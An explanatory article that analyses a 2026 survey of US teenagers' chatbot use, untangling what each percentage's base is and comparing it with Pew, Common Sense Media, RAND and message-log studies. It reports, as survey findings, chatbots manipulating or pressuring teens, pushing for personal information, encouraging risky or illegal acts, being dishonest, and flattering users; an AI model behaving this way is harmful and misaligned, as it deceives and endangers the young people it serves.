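# The 2026 Journal of Adolescence survey of US teenagers and AI chatbots

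## The survey and what each percentage describes

In May 2026, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, American criminal justice professors who study online harm to young people, published a survey on teenagers and AI chatbots. They asked 3,466 people aged 13 to 17 across the United States how often they used chatbots, what for, and whether a chatbot had ever behaved towards them in an unwanted or unsafe way. Three in five had tried one, and about one in ten used one daily or almost daily. Among those who had tried one, about a third had sought romantic companionship and almost a quarter had felt manipulated or pressured.

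Some of these figures are percentages of all teenagers, and others are percentages of only those who have used a chatbot. The group a percentage describes is called its base, and several reports of this survey omitted it.

### Chatbots, assistants and companions

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes each reply by predicting what should come next, one piece at a time. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* gives a similar explanation.

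A general assistant is a chatbot made for many tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, for example, can each explain an algebra problem, draft an email or chat about a bad day. An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, partner or fictional character. Some products are made for companionship, including Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid (Drexel University, 2026).

The two categories overlap, because a teenager can confide in ChatGPT without ever opening Replika. Researchers have handled this differently. The advocacy group Common Sense Media asked about companions in the research behind *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the group defined them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and counted ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude along with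 the dedicated apps. McClain, Anderson and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used the single word "chatbots" for ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai.

Hinduja and Patchin asked about "conversational AI (CAI) chatbots". Their abstract says adolescents use these systems for instruction, entertainment, companionship and advice, so the term seems to include assistants as well as companions. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026), a guide for parents from the online-safety organization ConnectSafely, uses "CAI chatbots" and "AI companions" interchangeably, a narrower meaning than the abstract suggests. Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement breaks the results down by product, so it is unclear whether the teenagers who sought romance did so with Character.AI or with ChatGPT.

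### Who ran the survey, and how

Hinduja teaches at Florida Atlantic University and Patchin at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire. They direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, which has spent two decades asking young people about abuse online. The center reports in *Cyberbullying Continues to Rise among Youth in the United States* that it has completed about twenty studies of American teens and tweens, with more than 30,000 participants. Like that earlier work, the chatbot survey lists specific bad experiences a teenager can have online and counts how many respondents report each one.

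Their article, "Risks and Harms of Conversational Artificial Intelligence (CAI) Chatbot Use Among US Youth", appeared in the *Journal of Adolescence*, not the similarly named *Journal of Adolescent Health*. Florida Atlantic University announced it on 12 May 2026. The article is closed access, and the figures below come from the university's release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, and from published reports. The most useful report is Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, which reprints the abstract in full.

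In the anonymous online survey, respondents reported how often, how intensively and why they used chatbots. They also answered questions about 13 kinds of unwanted or unsafe chatbot behavior, which the release calls harms, risks or harmful experiences. "Bad experience" is a more neutral term, since a teenager can have one without being harmed. The very mixed list includes a chatbot being dishonest, a chatbot pressing for secrets, a feeling of being monitored, and messages about suicide.

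The study used chi-squared tests to compare groups such as boys and girls. A chi-squared test compares the number of people in each group who gave an answer with the number expected if the groups did not differ, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. A small probability is a reason to think the gap is real, but it does not explain why the gap exists. In a sample of thousands, even quite small gaps will produce a small probability.

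Neither the release nor the abstract gives the date of the survey, but it was probably May 2025. In July 2025 the authors wrote, in the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb*, that they had recently surveyed about 3,500 teenagers aged 13 to 17, with quotas to match the census. *How to Prevent Cyberbullying with Technology*, a guide on the education website Master's in Data Science, gives the exact size of the center's May 2025 sample as 3,466. Two separate surveys are unlikely to have had exactly that many respondents. If they are the same survey, the answers describe teenagers' experiences with chatbots in spring 2025 and earlier, and were a year old when the article came out.

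### The results and their bases

The table gives the main results. Its last column converts every figure into a share of all teenagers, to the nearest whole percent.

| What teenagers reported | Published figure | Base | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot at least once or twice | 60.2% | all teenagers | 60% |
| Used one every day or nearly every day | 11.4% | all teenagers | 11% |
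| Used one every day | about 1 in 20 | all teenagers | about 5% |
| Used one for entertainment | 85% | users | 51% |
| Used one for advice or guidance | 65.6% | users | 39% |
| Used one for friendship | 60.1% | users | 36% |
| Used one for emotional or mental health support | 49.2% | users | 30% |
| Used one for romantic companionship | 35% | users | 21% |
| A chatbot asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | users | 19% |
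| Felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot | 23.1% | users | 14% |
| A chatbot encouraged unethical or illegal acts | 18.7% | users | 11% |
| A chatbot shared false information about them | 17.1% | users | 10% |
| A chatbot encouraged risky behavior | 15.2% | users | 9% |
| Exposure to self-harm messages | 14.7% | users | 9% |
| Exposure to suicidal messages | 13.0% | users | 8% |
| A chatbot was dishonest | 12.1% | users | 7% |
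| A chatbot was biased | 9% | users | 5% |
| At least one of the 13 bad experiences | 47.1% | probably users | 28% |

It is clear which group each percentage in the first eight rows describes. The release gives the figures for use as shares of teens and the reasons for use as shares of "teens who had used CAI chatbots". For romance, the release gives only "more than one-third". The 35% comes from a story by the news service HealthDay, which the pharmacy Bloomington Drug republished on its website as *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026). That figure is also a share of those who had used chatbots.

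Neither the release nor the abstract specifies which group the percentages for individual bad experiences are based on. Gallagher reports them as shares of chatbot users, which is the natural way to count, since someone who has never used a chatbot could not have felt manipulated by one.

The wording of one row is also inconsistent. In the abstract, 17.1% of respondents "received false information", while in the release, a chatbot had shared false information *about them*. The release's version is more believable, because chatbots make factual errors often enough that 17% would be a strangely low share of respondents to have ever encountered one.

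Multiplying a percentage of users by the share of teenagers who are users gives a percentage of all teenagers. If 60.2% of teenagers are users and 35% of users have sought romantic companionship, then about 21% of all teenagers have done so (0.602 × 0.35 = 0.21). Of the 3,466 teenagers surveyed, that is about 2,087 users, about 730 of whom have sought romantic companionship. Similarly, the 23.1% of users who have felt manipulated or pressured make up about 14% of all teenagers (0.602 × 0.231 = 0.139).

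Both percentages are correct, but they describe different groups. A parent whose child already uses a chatbot will want the share of users. Estimating how many American teenagers have looked for romance with a chatbot requires the share of all teenagers, because the share of users would make the estimate two thirds too high.

### Daily use and nearly daily use

The release reports that 11.4% of teenagers use a chatbot "every day or nearly every day" and that "about 1 in 20" use one daily. The 11.4% must include the daily users, so more than half of that group use a chatbot nearly every day but not every day. The release's headline, "11.4% Use Them Daily", applies the larger figure to daily use alone, which roughly doubles the number of daily users.

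About 19% of the teenagers who have ever used a chatbot use one daily or nearly so (11.4% of all teenagers surveyed, divided by the 60.2% who have ever used one). The rest use one less often, and some may have tried one only once or twice.

Even if every teenager who uses a chatbot daily or nearly daily had sought romantic companionship, they would make up only 11.4 of the 21 percentage points. So at least 46% of the teenagers who reported seeking romance with a chatbot use one less often than that, and the real proportion is surely higher. The 35% therefore cannot all be in steady relationships with an AI partner. Many of them must have tried it a few times, or do it now and then.

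### The two readings of 47.1%

The most widely repeated figure, 47.1%, is the share of teenagers who had at least one bad experience, and its base is the least clear of any figure in the survey. The release's opening summary refers to "nearly half of users", and a later quotation from Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users", but a sentence between them gives 47.1% as the share of "the teens surveyed". The abstract gives the figure right after remarking that many American teenagers use chatbots, without specifying whether it is a share of all the teenagers surveyed or only of those who use chatbots.

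If 47.1% is the share of the 2,087 users who have had a bad experience with a chatbot, that is about 980 teenagers, or 28% of everyone surveyed. If it is a share of everyone surveyed, it comes to about 1,630 teenagers, or 78% of users, since only users could have had such an experience.

The second reading is arithmetically possible, though 78% would be remarkably high for a group with so many occasional users. Most of the reports support the first. Gallagher writes that 47.1% of "CAI users" had experienced at least one form of harm. Madwantsi (2026), writing for a South African newspaper in *5 reasons young teens are at risk from conversational AI*, refers to "nearly half of young users", and the Neuroscience News summary refers to nearly half of teenagers using these chatbots. HealthDay's story instead reports 47% of "the teens surveyed", which supports the second reading.

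Most of these reports reworked the same release, so they are not independent evidence. HealthDay's phrase matches the release's odd sentence word for word. Two reports deserve more weight. Gallagher's gives figures for dishonest chatbots (12.1%) and biased ones (9%) that appear in neither the release nor the abstract, so Gallagher had probably seen the article or its data. Neuroscience News's editors state that they reviewed the journal paper in full. Both reports apply the figure to users, as does Hinduja's own quotation. The figure very likely does describe users, and 28% is the better estimate for teenagers as a whole.

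The abstract gives percentages for seven bad experiences, which add up to 134.1%. If those percentages and the 47.1% total for any bad experience share the same base, whichever base that is, teenagers with any bad experience reported an average of 2.8 of the seven (134.1 ÷ 47.1). Including the other six items can only raise that average. So bad experiences were clustered, with about half of users reporting none and the rest tending to report several.

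### How an earlier figure lost its base

An earlier paper by the same two authors included a percentage that could be misread. Hinduja and Patchin (2025) studied the link between cyberbullying and symptoms of trauma, using a 2023 survey of 5,005 American teenagers. The analysis covered only the 2,697 (53.9%) who had been cyberbullied at least once. Of these, 87.2% had experienced one or more of 18 listed forms of cyberbullying in the previous 30 days. Hinduja and Patchin warned in the text that this did not mean 87.2% of American youth had.

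The publicity left out this warning. Even the paper's abstract presents the 2,697 teenagers as a nationally representative sample, without mentioning that all of them had been cyberbullied. Galoustian (2025) wrote in the university's release, *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids*, that "Nearly 90% of teens experienced some form of cyberbullying". Six days later, HealthDay (2025) ran the headline *9 in 10 US teens have been cyberbullied*. In fact, 53.9% of the teenagers surveyed had been cyberbullied at some point, and 47% (0.539 × 0.872) had been cyberbullied in the previous 30 days.

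Some coverage of the chatbot survey presents a percentage of users as a percentage of all teenagers. Madwantsi reports that 85% of "teens" use chatbots for entertainment, but the survey found that 85% of chatbot users do, which is about 51% of teenagers. Madwantsi also reports that "between 13% and 19% of teens" said a chatbot encouraged dangerous behavior, and Neuroscience News gives the same range for "surveyed teens". If those figures are percentages of users, as Gallagher reports, the range for all teenagers is 8% to 11%.

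## What counts as using a chatbot

The percentage of teenagers who use chatbots also depends on how a survey defines use. Hinduja and Patchin counted anyone who had used a chatbot "at least once or twice", which included 60.2% of teenagers. Newer surveys have produced higher figures. In the latest, published on 27 October 2026, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, according to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but some comes from differences in the questions, because a teenager who once asked ChatGPT about an algebra problem would count as a user in only one of the surveys.

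### The questions behind the figures

Common Sense Media counted use in three different ways in 2026. Its October survey covered free time, while *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) covers only schoolwork. For the broadest survey, Common Sense Media (2026) had the research firm SSRS survey 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March, reaching them through parents on its standing panel. The children first read a definition of AI that listed chatbots, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, image generators, learning tools and writing assistants. Among them, 86% had used some form of AI, but 67% had used a chatbot. The chatbot figure was 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17, which comes to about 73% of teenagers.

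The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked a narrower question. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The polling firm Ipsos invited them through their parents, whom it had recruited to its panel by random sampling, mostly from lists of home addresses. Pew asked teenagers who had heard of chatbots whether they "ever use" one "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and 64% of the whole sample said they did. Only 51% of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, and another 28% were unsure.

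Pew's phrase "ever use" is in the present tense, so a teenager who tried a chatbot in 2023 and lost interest could honestly answer no to Pew and yes to Hinduja and Patchin.

Common Sense Media's 2025 survey asked about AI companions. The research organization NORC questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025, 719 from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from an opt-in one (EMARKETER, *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*, 2025). Besides the phrase "digital friends or characters", the definition in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* includes examples such as chatting about your day or role-playing with a fictional character, and a statement that the survey is "NOT about AI tools like homework helpers". Even so, 72% said they had used a companion.

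The same survey classed 52% of teenagers as regular users, which meant a few times a month or more. Axios had to correct a story that had described this as daily use. Daily users made up 13%, and another 21% chatted a few times a week. These are probably shares of all teenagers, because Common Sense Media's usage chart is based on all 1,060 respondents. BusinessGhana reports them as shares of regular users, which would put daily use at only 7% of teenagers.

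Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, combined the two categories and asked about any "AI chatbot or companion". In its 2025 survey of more than 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, 67% had used one (Thorn, *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm*, 2026). Among teenagers alone, the figure was three in four (Thorn, *Young people are turning to AI after online harm*, 2026).

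The highest figure for daily use comes from the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital. The lab surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers in three countries, and *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 36% of the Americans used chatbots daily. At the start of the questionnaire, which is printed with the lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), the lab told teenagers that it would ask about chatbots for learning, creativity and advice, so someone who used ChatGPT only for homework would have known that this counted.

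| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counted as use | Ever used | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinduja and Patchin | probably May 2025 | 3,466 aged 13–17 | a "CAI chatbot", at least once or twice | 60% | about 5%, or 11% with "nearly every day" |
| Common Sense Media, companions | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | AI companions, without homework helpers | 72% | 13% |
| Thorn | 2025 | over 1,000 aged 9–17 | a chatbot or companion | 67% (teenagers: about 75%) | – |
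| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | a chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai | 64% | about 30% |
| Common Sense Media, all AI | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | chatbots for "ever", any AI for "daily" | 67% (teenagers: about 73%) | 29% of teenagers |
| Digital Wellness Lab | published May 2026 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | chatbots, including for learning | – | 36% |
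| Youth AI Safety Institute | published October 2026 | 1,211 aged 9–17 | AI in free time | 65% (teenagers: 77%) | – |

### Four hard cases

A girl who reads the AI summary at the top of her Google results but never opens a chatbot has used AI by the March 2026 definition, but she is not a chatbot user in the ordinary sense. She has not held a conversation, and she may not have chosen to use AI at all. In that survey, 75% of children had used such summaries, more than had used chatbots. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who advised on the survey, distinguishes in a newsletter, *New data*, between purposeful use and use that is built into habits children already have.

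A boy who asks Meta AI, the chatbot inside Instagram, to suggest a caption is harder to classify. Teenagers can message Meta AI directly or talk to one of its characters, and Pew asked about it by name. But the boy might not think of it when a survey gives only ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples, since to him it is part of Instagram. The same goes for the bot in Snapchat. Surveys that do not name these bots probably miss some of the teenagers who use nothing else.

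A teenager who has asked ChatGPT a single homework question counts as a user in the March 2026 survey. She probably counts as one in Pew's survey too, if she thinks one question amounts to "ever" using it. The 2025 companion survey would probably not count her, and neither would a survey of free time.

A teenager might open Character.AI once, argue with a cartoon villain for ten minutes and delete the app. He has used a companion, so he is included in the 72% and also meets Hinduja and Patchin's threshold. "Ever used" conveys little about how often teenagers use companions, because he counts the same as a teenager who talks to that villain every night.

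### Which chatbots teenagers use

Far more teenagers use ChatGPT than any other chatbot. In Pew's survey, 59% had used it, against 23% for Google's Gemini and 20% for Meta AI, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 14% had used Microsoft's Copilot, 9% Character.AI and 3% Claude. When Common Sense Media asked children in March 2026 which AI they used most often, 40% answered ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product, a category that includes search summaries. The published list of answers has no category for companion apps.

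These figures make the 72% for companions look odd. Common Sense Media describes Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers, yet only 9% of Pew's respondents had used it. Most of the 72% must have been thinking of something else, very likely ChatGPT. And 46% of teenagers regarded companions as a tool or program, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from the California School Boards Association. So the survey seems to have picked up a good deal of ordinary chatbot use, despite the instruction about homework helpers.

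### Why the figures for "ever used" are close

Thorn's 67% is close to Pew's 64%, but Thorn's sample included children as young as nine. Among teenagers alone, the 2025 surveys range from 60% (Hinduja and Patchin) to about 75% (Thorn), which is fairly close given that the four surveys used different questions.

Questions that define chatbot use differently can get similar answers partly because a single occasion counts as use. Most teenagers who use chatbots have used them for several things, so removing one purpose from the definition excludes few people. Among Pew's users, 89% had used a chatbot to search for information, 85% for schoolwork and 74% for fun. The companion survey suggests that respondents also interpret definitions loosely, which makes the answers to different questions more similar.

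How a survey recruits its sample can still change the figure a lot. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils in schools, which found that 90% had used a chatbot, even though some of the pupils were only nine.

### Why the figures for daily use are not

Daily use was 11.4% in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, about 30% in Pew's and 36% in the Digital Wellness Lab's. Hinduja and Patchin's figure includes teenagers who use chatbots nearly every day, and without them it is about 5%.

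Neither number is exactly comparable to Pew's, because Pew's scale had no option between "about once a day" and "several times a week". Some teenagers who use a chatbot five or six days a week will have picked "about once a day". The figure comparable to Pew's 30% is therefore somewhere between 5% and 11.4%. Even 11.4% is lower than the share of Pew's heaviest users alone. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports that 16% of teenagers used chatbots several times a day or almost constantly.

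The wording could explain much of this. The best evidence is the March 2026 survey, which asked the same children how often they used AI for each of several purposes. Of those who used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork and 21% did so daily. For practicing conversations or social skills, the figures were 40% and 5%. The share who had ever used it was about half as large for conversation as for schoolwork, while the share who used it daily was only about a quarter as large. A question that makes teenagers think of conversation will therefore lower reported daily use much more than it lowers reports of ever having used a chatbot.

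This works only if teenagers think of conversation. Leaving out homework would not be enough, since 24% of the children who used AI used it daily for entertainment, slightly more than the share who used it daily for schoolwork.

The companion survey fits the pattern. Its participants had instructions to ignore homework helpers, and 13% reported using a companion daily, less than half of Pew's figure for daily chatbot use. Among teenagers who had ever used a companion, about 18% used one daily (13 ÷ 72), compared with nearly half of Pew's chatbot users.

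The timing of the surveys explains less of the difference. Hinduja and Patchin probably ran their survey in May 2025, four or five months before Pew's. For growth alone to explain the difference, daily use would have had to almost triple over the summer, while the share of teenagers who had ever used a chatbot rose by four percentage points. There was no sign of such rapid growth afterwards either. In March 2026, Common Sense Media found that 29% of teenagers used AI of any kind daily, about the same share as Pew had found for chatbots alone six months earlier. Timing also can't explain any of the difference between Hinduja and Patchin's survey and the companion survey if both took place in the same spring.

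Any differences in the results that question wording and survey dates don't explain come from the samples or from how carefully people answered. The published figures aren't enough to calculate how large those remaining differences are.

### What Hinduja and Patchin's question covered

No available account gives the wording of the survey question or the products it named, and Florida Atlantic University's release does not define "CAI chatbot". It is therefore unknown whether the teenagers were answering about general assistants, including for homework, or only about chatbots used for conversation.

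The abstract mentions instruction among the uses of these systems, the release says that many teenagers use them for school, and 60% is close to Pew's 64%. These details suggest a broad question, but the reasons for use suggest a narrower one. Entertainment was well ahead of every other reason, and the release gives no figure for schoolwork. Among users in Pew's survey, schoolwork was ahead of fun, and in the March 2026 survey it was four points behind. If Hinduja and Patchin had offered schoolwork as a reason to teenagers who were thinking of ChatGPT, it should have come close to entertainment. Either schoolwork was not on the list, or the respondents had a different kind of use in mind. Their users were also more than twice as likely to report friendship as a reason as Pew's users were to report casual conversation.

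The demographic results leave it unclear whether the surveys differ because of their definitions or their samples. Hinduja and Patchin found that boys were more likely than girls to have used a chatbot, that Hispanic teenagers were less likely than white ones, and that age made no meaningful difference. Pew found almost equal use among girls (64%) and boys (63%). It also found higher use among Black and Hispanic teenagers (just under 70%) than among white ones (58%), and higher use at ages 15 to 17 (68%) than at 13 and 14 (57%), as the Californian television station KION reported. A narrow question might explain why Hinduja and Patchin found no meaningful age difference, since older teenagers use AI more for schoolwork. But it does not explain why they found higher use among boys. In the companion survey, which used the narrow question, boys were more likely than girls to have never used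 a chatbot (31% against 25%), so the gender result looks more like a difference between samples than between definitions.

If the question was broad, Hinduja and Patchin's users are much the same group as Pew's, mostly teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework. In that case, the two surveys' figures for daily use contradict each other, and at least one is very inaccurate. About a third of ordinary chatbot users would also have sought romance with a chatbot.

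If the survey defined chatbot use narrowly, the contradiction with Pew mostly goes away. Pew would count a teenager who checks equations with ChatGPT every evening as a daily user, while Hinduja and Patchin might not count them as a user at all. The 60.2% figure would then understate how many teenagers have used any kind of chatbot. The percentages for friendship and romance would describe teenagers who already talk to chatbots socially, and would be too high to apply to those who use one only for homework.

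The estimate that 21% of all teenagers have sought romantic companionship is the same on either reading, because it counts the same people in the same sample. The estimate that 28% have had a bad experience is less certain. If the question was narrow, teenagers who use ChatGPT only for schoolwork might not have reported bad experiences with it, and the true share could be higher.

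## Friendship, emotional support and romance with chatbots

Chatbot users in Hinduja and Patchin's survey gave an average of about three of the five reasons for use. The percentages for these reasons, from 85% for entertainment to about 35% for romantic companionship, add up to 295%. Entertainment and romance add up to 120%, so at least 20% of users reported both. More than half of those who sought romance with a chatbot therefore also used one for fun, though not necessarily in the same conversation.

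Teenagers who used a chatbot for friendship did not necessarily form a relationship with it. Florida Atlantic University gives no figures for how often or how long teenagers used chatbots for each reason, so the 60.1% who reported friendship include teenagers who talk to the same character every day as well as those who chatted with a bot on one lonely evening and would probably not call it a friend.

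### What romantic companionship means

The published accounts of the survey don't define romantic companionship. A reasonable definition is that a teenager seeks it when they treat a chatbot as a date or partner and want affection from it, even if only for one evening. This excludes several things that a questionnaire can easily confuse with romance.

Dating advice is the easiest use to exclude from romantic companionship. A boy who asks ChatGPT how to answer a text from a girl he likes is interested in the girl, and the survey had a separate category for advice. A boy who asks a chatbot to play the girl so that he can rehearse is harder to classify. Ortiz, a researcher interviewed in Syracuse University's *Communications, Law & Policy Researcher Examines Use of AI* (2026), asks whether practicing flirting with an AI companion could help someone talk to a human partner. Such practice doesn't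 meet the definition of romantic companionship, because the affection is meant for someone else, but the boy might well report it as romance because he flirted with a chatbot.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) classified messages that young people had typed, and counted any romantic, flirty or affectionate but nonsexual scenario of at least two turns as romantic role-play. Asking for a love story about two vampires is a writing task, but a girl who plays one vampire while the chatbot plays the other is role-playing. Researchers who read her messages would struggle to tell whether she is enjoying the plot or the attention. For instance, "My cheeks blushed when he called me pretty", one of the examples the researchers invented to protect privacy, could come from an aspiring novelist or from someone with a crush on the chatbot.

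Flirting as a joke does not count either. Two friends who dare a chatbot to propose marriage and then share the screenshot want a laugh, not affection, but they might still answer yes to a question about romance, particularly one that mentions flirting.

Sexual role-play can happen without romance, and Maheux and colleagues coded the two separately. The reasons published from Hinduja and Patchin's survey don't include a sexual category. A teenager who used a chatbot for sexual role-play would have had to report it as romance or entertainment, or leave it out, so the 35% may include some of this use.

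The definition includes both lasting attachment and brief experimentation. A girl who has said good night to the same character for four months counts the same as a girl who tried a virtual boyfriend for ten minutes. At least 46% of those who had sought romance used chatbots less often than nearly every day, so many of them probably had no lasting attachment.

Other surveys suggest that strong attachment is uncommon. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% did the reverse. The research company Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 and classed 9% of those who used AI as "emotionally entangled superusers", according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. That label covers emotional reliance in general, so the share with a lasting romantic attachment is presumably smaller.

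### Romance in other surveys

Common Sense Media asked teenagers which of several phrases described how they "use or view" AI companions. Eight percent of all teenagers, or about 11% of those who had used a companion, chose "for romantic or flirtatious interactions". The comparable figures from Hinduja and Patchin are 21% of all teenagers and 35% of users.

The difference is large for two surveys of the same age group that probably took place in the same spring. Common Sense Media's phrase includes flirting, which should have raised its figure. But the organization asked how teenagers use companions now, so someone who had flirted with one a year earlier and stopped might not have chosen that phrase.

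Some reports make romance with chatbots look much more common than it is. Michigan Public republished an NPR story about Common Sense Media's survey under the headline *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat*, which combines two very different activities. Most teenagers in the survey had used an AI companion for something, but only 8% described their use as romantic or flirtatious.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, asked high school students whether they *or someone they knew* had used AI to have a romantic relationship. Nearly one in five said yes, according to Fox News' *Child psychiatrist addresses concerns over AI*. That result is possible even if very few students had such a relationship. If 1% had one, and each student knew about the love lives of 20 others, about 19% could truthfully answer yes (1 − 0.99²¹ = 0.19).

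### Friendship and emotional support

McClain and colleagues at Pew found that 16% of all teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These figures work out to 25% and 19% of the 64% who used chatbots. A far larger share of users in Hinduja and Patchin's survey reported friendship than users in Pew's reported casual conversation, even though casual conversation seems to require less.

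In Common Sense Media's survey, 12% of all teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support and 9% as a friend or best friend. 18% used them to practice conversation or social skills, and 12% for role-playing or imaginative scenarios. Teenagers could choose more than one answer, and 33% chose at least one social use, including romance. Companion users could also give up to three reasons for using them. Of these users, 30% chose entertainment and 28% curiosity about the technology, while only 6% chose that it helped them feel less lonely.

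More recently, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes the survey's finding that 33% had an AI companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a close human friend.

### The RAND survey of mental health advice

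The research organization RAND has looked at emotional support in more detail. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. RAND had recruited its panel from random samples of home addresses, and 58.4% of the young people it invited took part.

In the survey, 19.2% of all respondents said they had ever sought advice or help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Only those who had ever used a chatbot were asked this question. The share was highest, at 24.1%, among those aged 18 to 21, who made up two fifths of the weighted sample. This implies a share of about 16% among 12- to 17-year-olds.

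About 43% of those who had sought such advice did so at least monthly, and 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of everyone surveyed. The advice was "somewhat" helpful to 66.7% and "very" helpful to 25.0%, so 91.7% found it helpful overall. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) cautions that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. The ratings measure satisfaction, and young people can be satisfied with bad advice.

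Most of the teenagers who had sought advice from chatbots (63.3%) had told no one about it. Friends were the most common confidants (28.0%), ahead of trusted adults such as parents, teachers or doctors (16.4%). Some teenagers may have expected disapproval. In Pew's survey, emotional support or advice was the only use that a majority of parents were not OK with.

RAND's announcement describes a rise of more than 40% in a year, from 13.1% to 19.2%, but the two surveys are not straightforward to compare. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) dates the earlier survey to February and March 2025, which puts the two eight or nine months apart, though the later paper dates the earlier survey to 2024. The earlier question asked about generative AI and about feeling sad, angry or nervous, but did not include "stressed". Some of the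 earlier survey's respondents also came from a different panel.

The added word may matter a lot, because schoolwork stresses many teenagers who would not call themselves sad. The published percentages imply that the share among 12- to 17-year-olds doubled, from about 8% to 16%, while the share among 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%.

The share of respondents who sought advice from chatbots at least monthly did not rise. It was 8.6% in the earlier survey (65.5% of the 13.1% who had sought advice) and 8.2% in the later one (42.8% of the 19.2% who had). The whole increase in advice-seeking came from people who had asked for advice less than once a month. Some of them had probably started using chatbots this way between the surveys, while others may have answered yes only because of the new wording.

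### What young people typed to chatbots

Maheux and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by studying the messages themselves. The researchers were from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Aura, a company that sells a parental monitoring app. Parents install the app on a child's phone or tablet, and an optional keyboard records what the child types. The study covered 3,363 American children and teenagers who had the keyboard switched on and had used at least one of 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The data included only their side of each conversation.

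About 69% of them were 13 to 17. Most of the others were younger, and the parents of 227 had not given an age. Eight were listed as one year old, so either the ages were wrong or someone else was using the devices.

The researchers counted 42,355 "user-app-days", each of which is everything one person typed into one app on one day. The typical participant used AI apps on 4 days, but one used them on 247.

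The team began with Common Sense Media's categories and added others while reading the messages, ending up with 11 themes. A language model then assigned every user-app-day to one or more themes. The team checked the model against 360 records that two people had labeled. On the 40 records that both people labeled, their agreement scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that falls when it misses a theme or assigns one that isn't there. Its accuracy is decent overall but much less certain for romantic role-play, which appeared in only about 30 of the 360 records if they resembled the rest.

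| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework or questions | 83.1% | 62.2% |
| Nothing but a greeting that day | 33.4% | 5.5% |
| Friend-like conversation | 25.3% | 6.2% |
| Violence | 20.9% | 15.3% |
| Role-play, neither romantic nor sexual | 18.5% | 8.8% |
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| Requests for sexual material or information | 15.7% | 3.2% |
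| Help with real social situations | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Support with anger or frustration | 8.2% | 1.5% |

Sexual role-play appeared on five times as many user-app-days as support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness, but only about 1.3 times as many people engaged in it. They did so on an average of about 12 user-app-days each, compared with 3 for people who used chatbots for that kind of support. People typed the most words on days with violence, followed by days with sexual role-play and then romantic role-play.

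"Violence" here includes punches and killings in made-up stories, so the 20.9% are not young people who threatened anyone. Violence often appeared on the same days as sexual and romantic role-play. Sometimes these were in separate conversations, but the researchers also saw a lot of explicit role-play that was both sexual and violent.

Sexual and romantic role-play made up a larger share of younger children's use. Among users under 12, sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days and romantic role-play on 6% to 14%, depending on age. At 16 and 17, each appeared on 2% to 8% of user-app-days, and 80% involved using the chatbot as a tool. Older teenagers use chatbots more for schoolwork, which by itself reduces the share of days spent on other uses.

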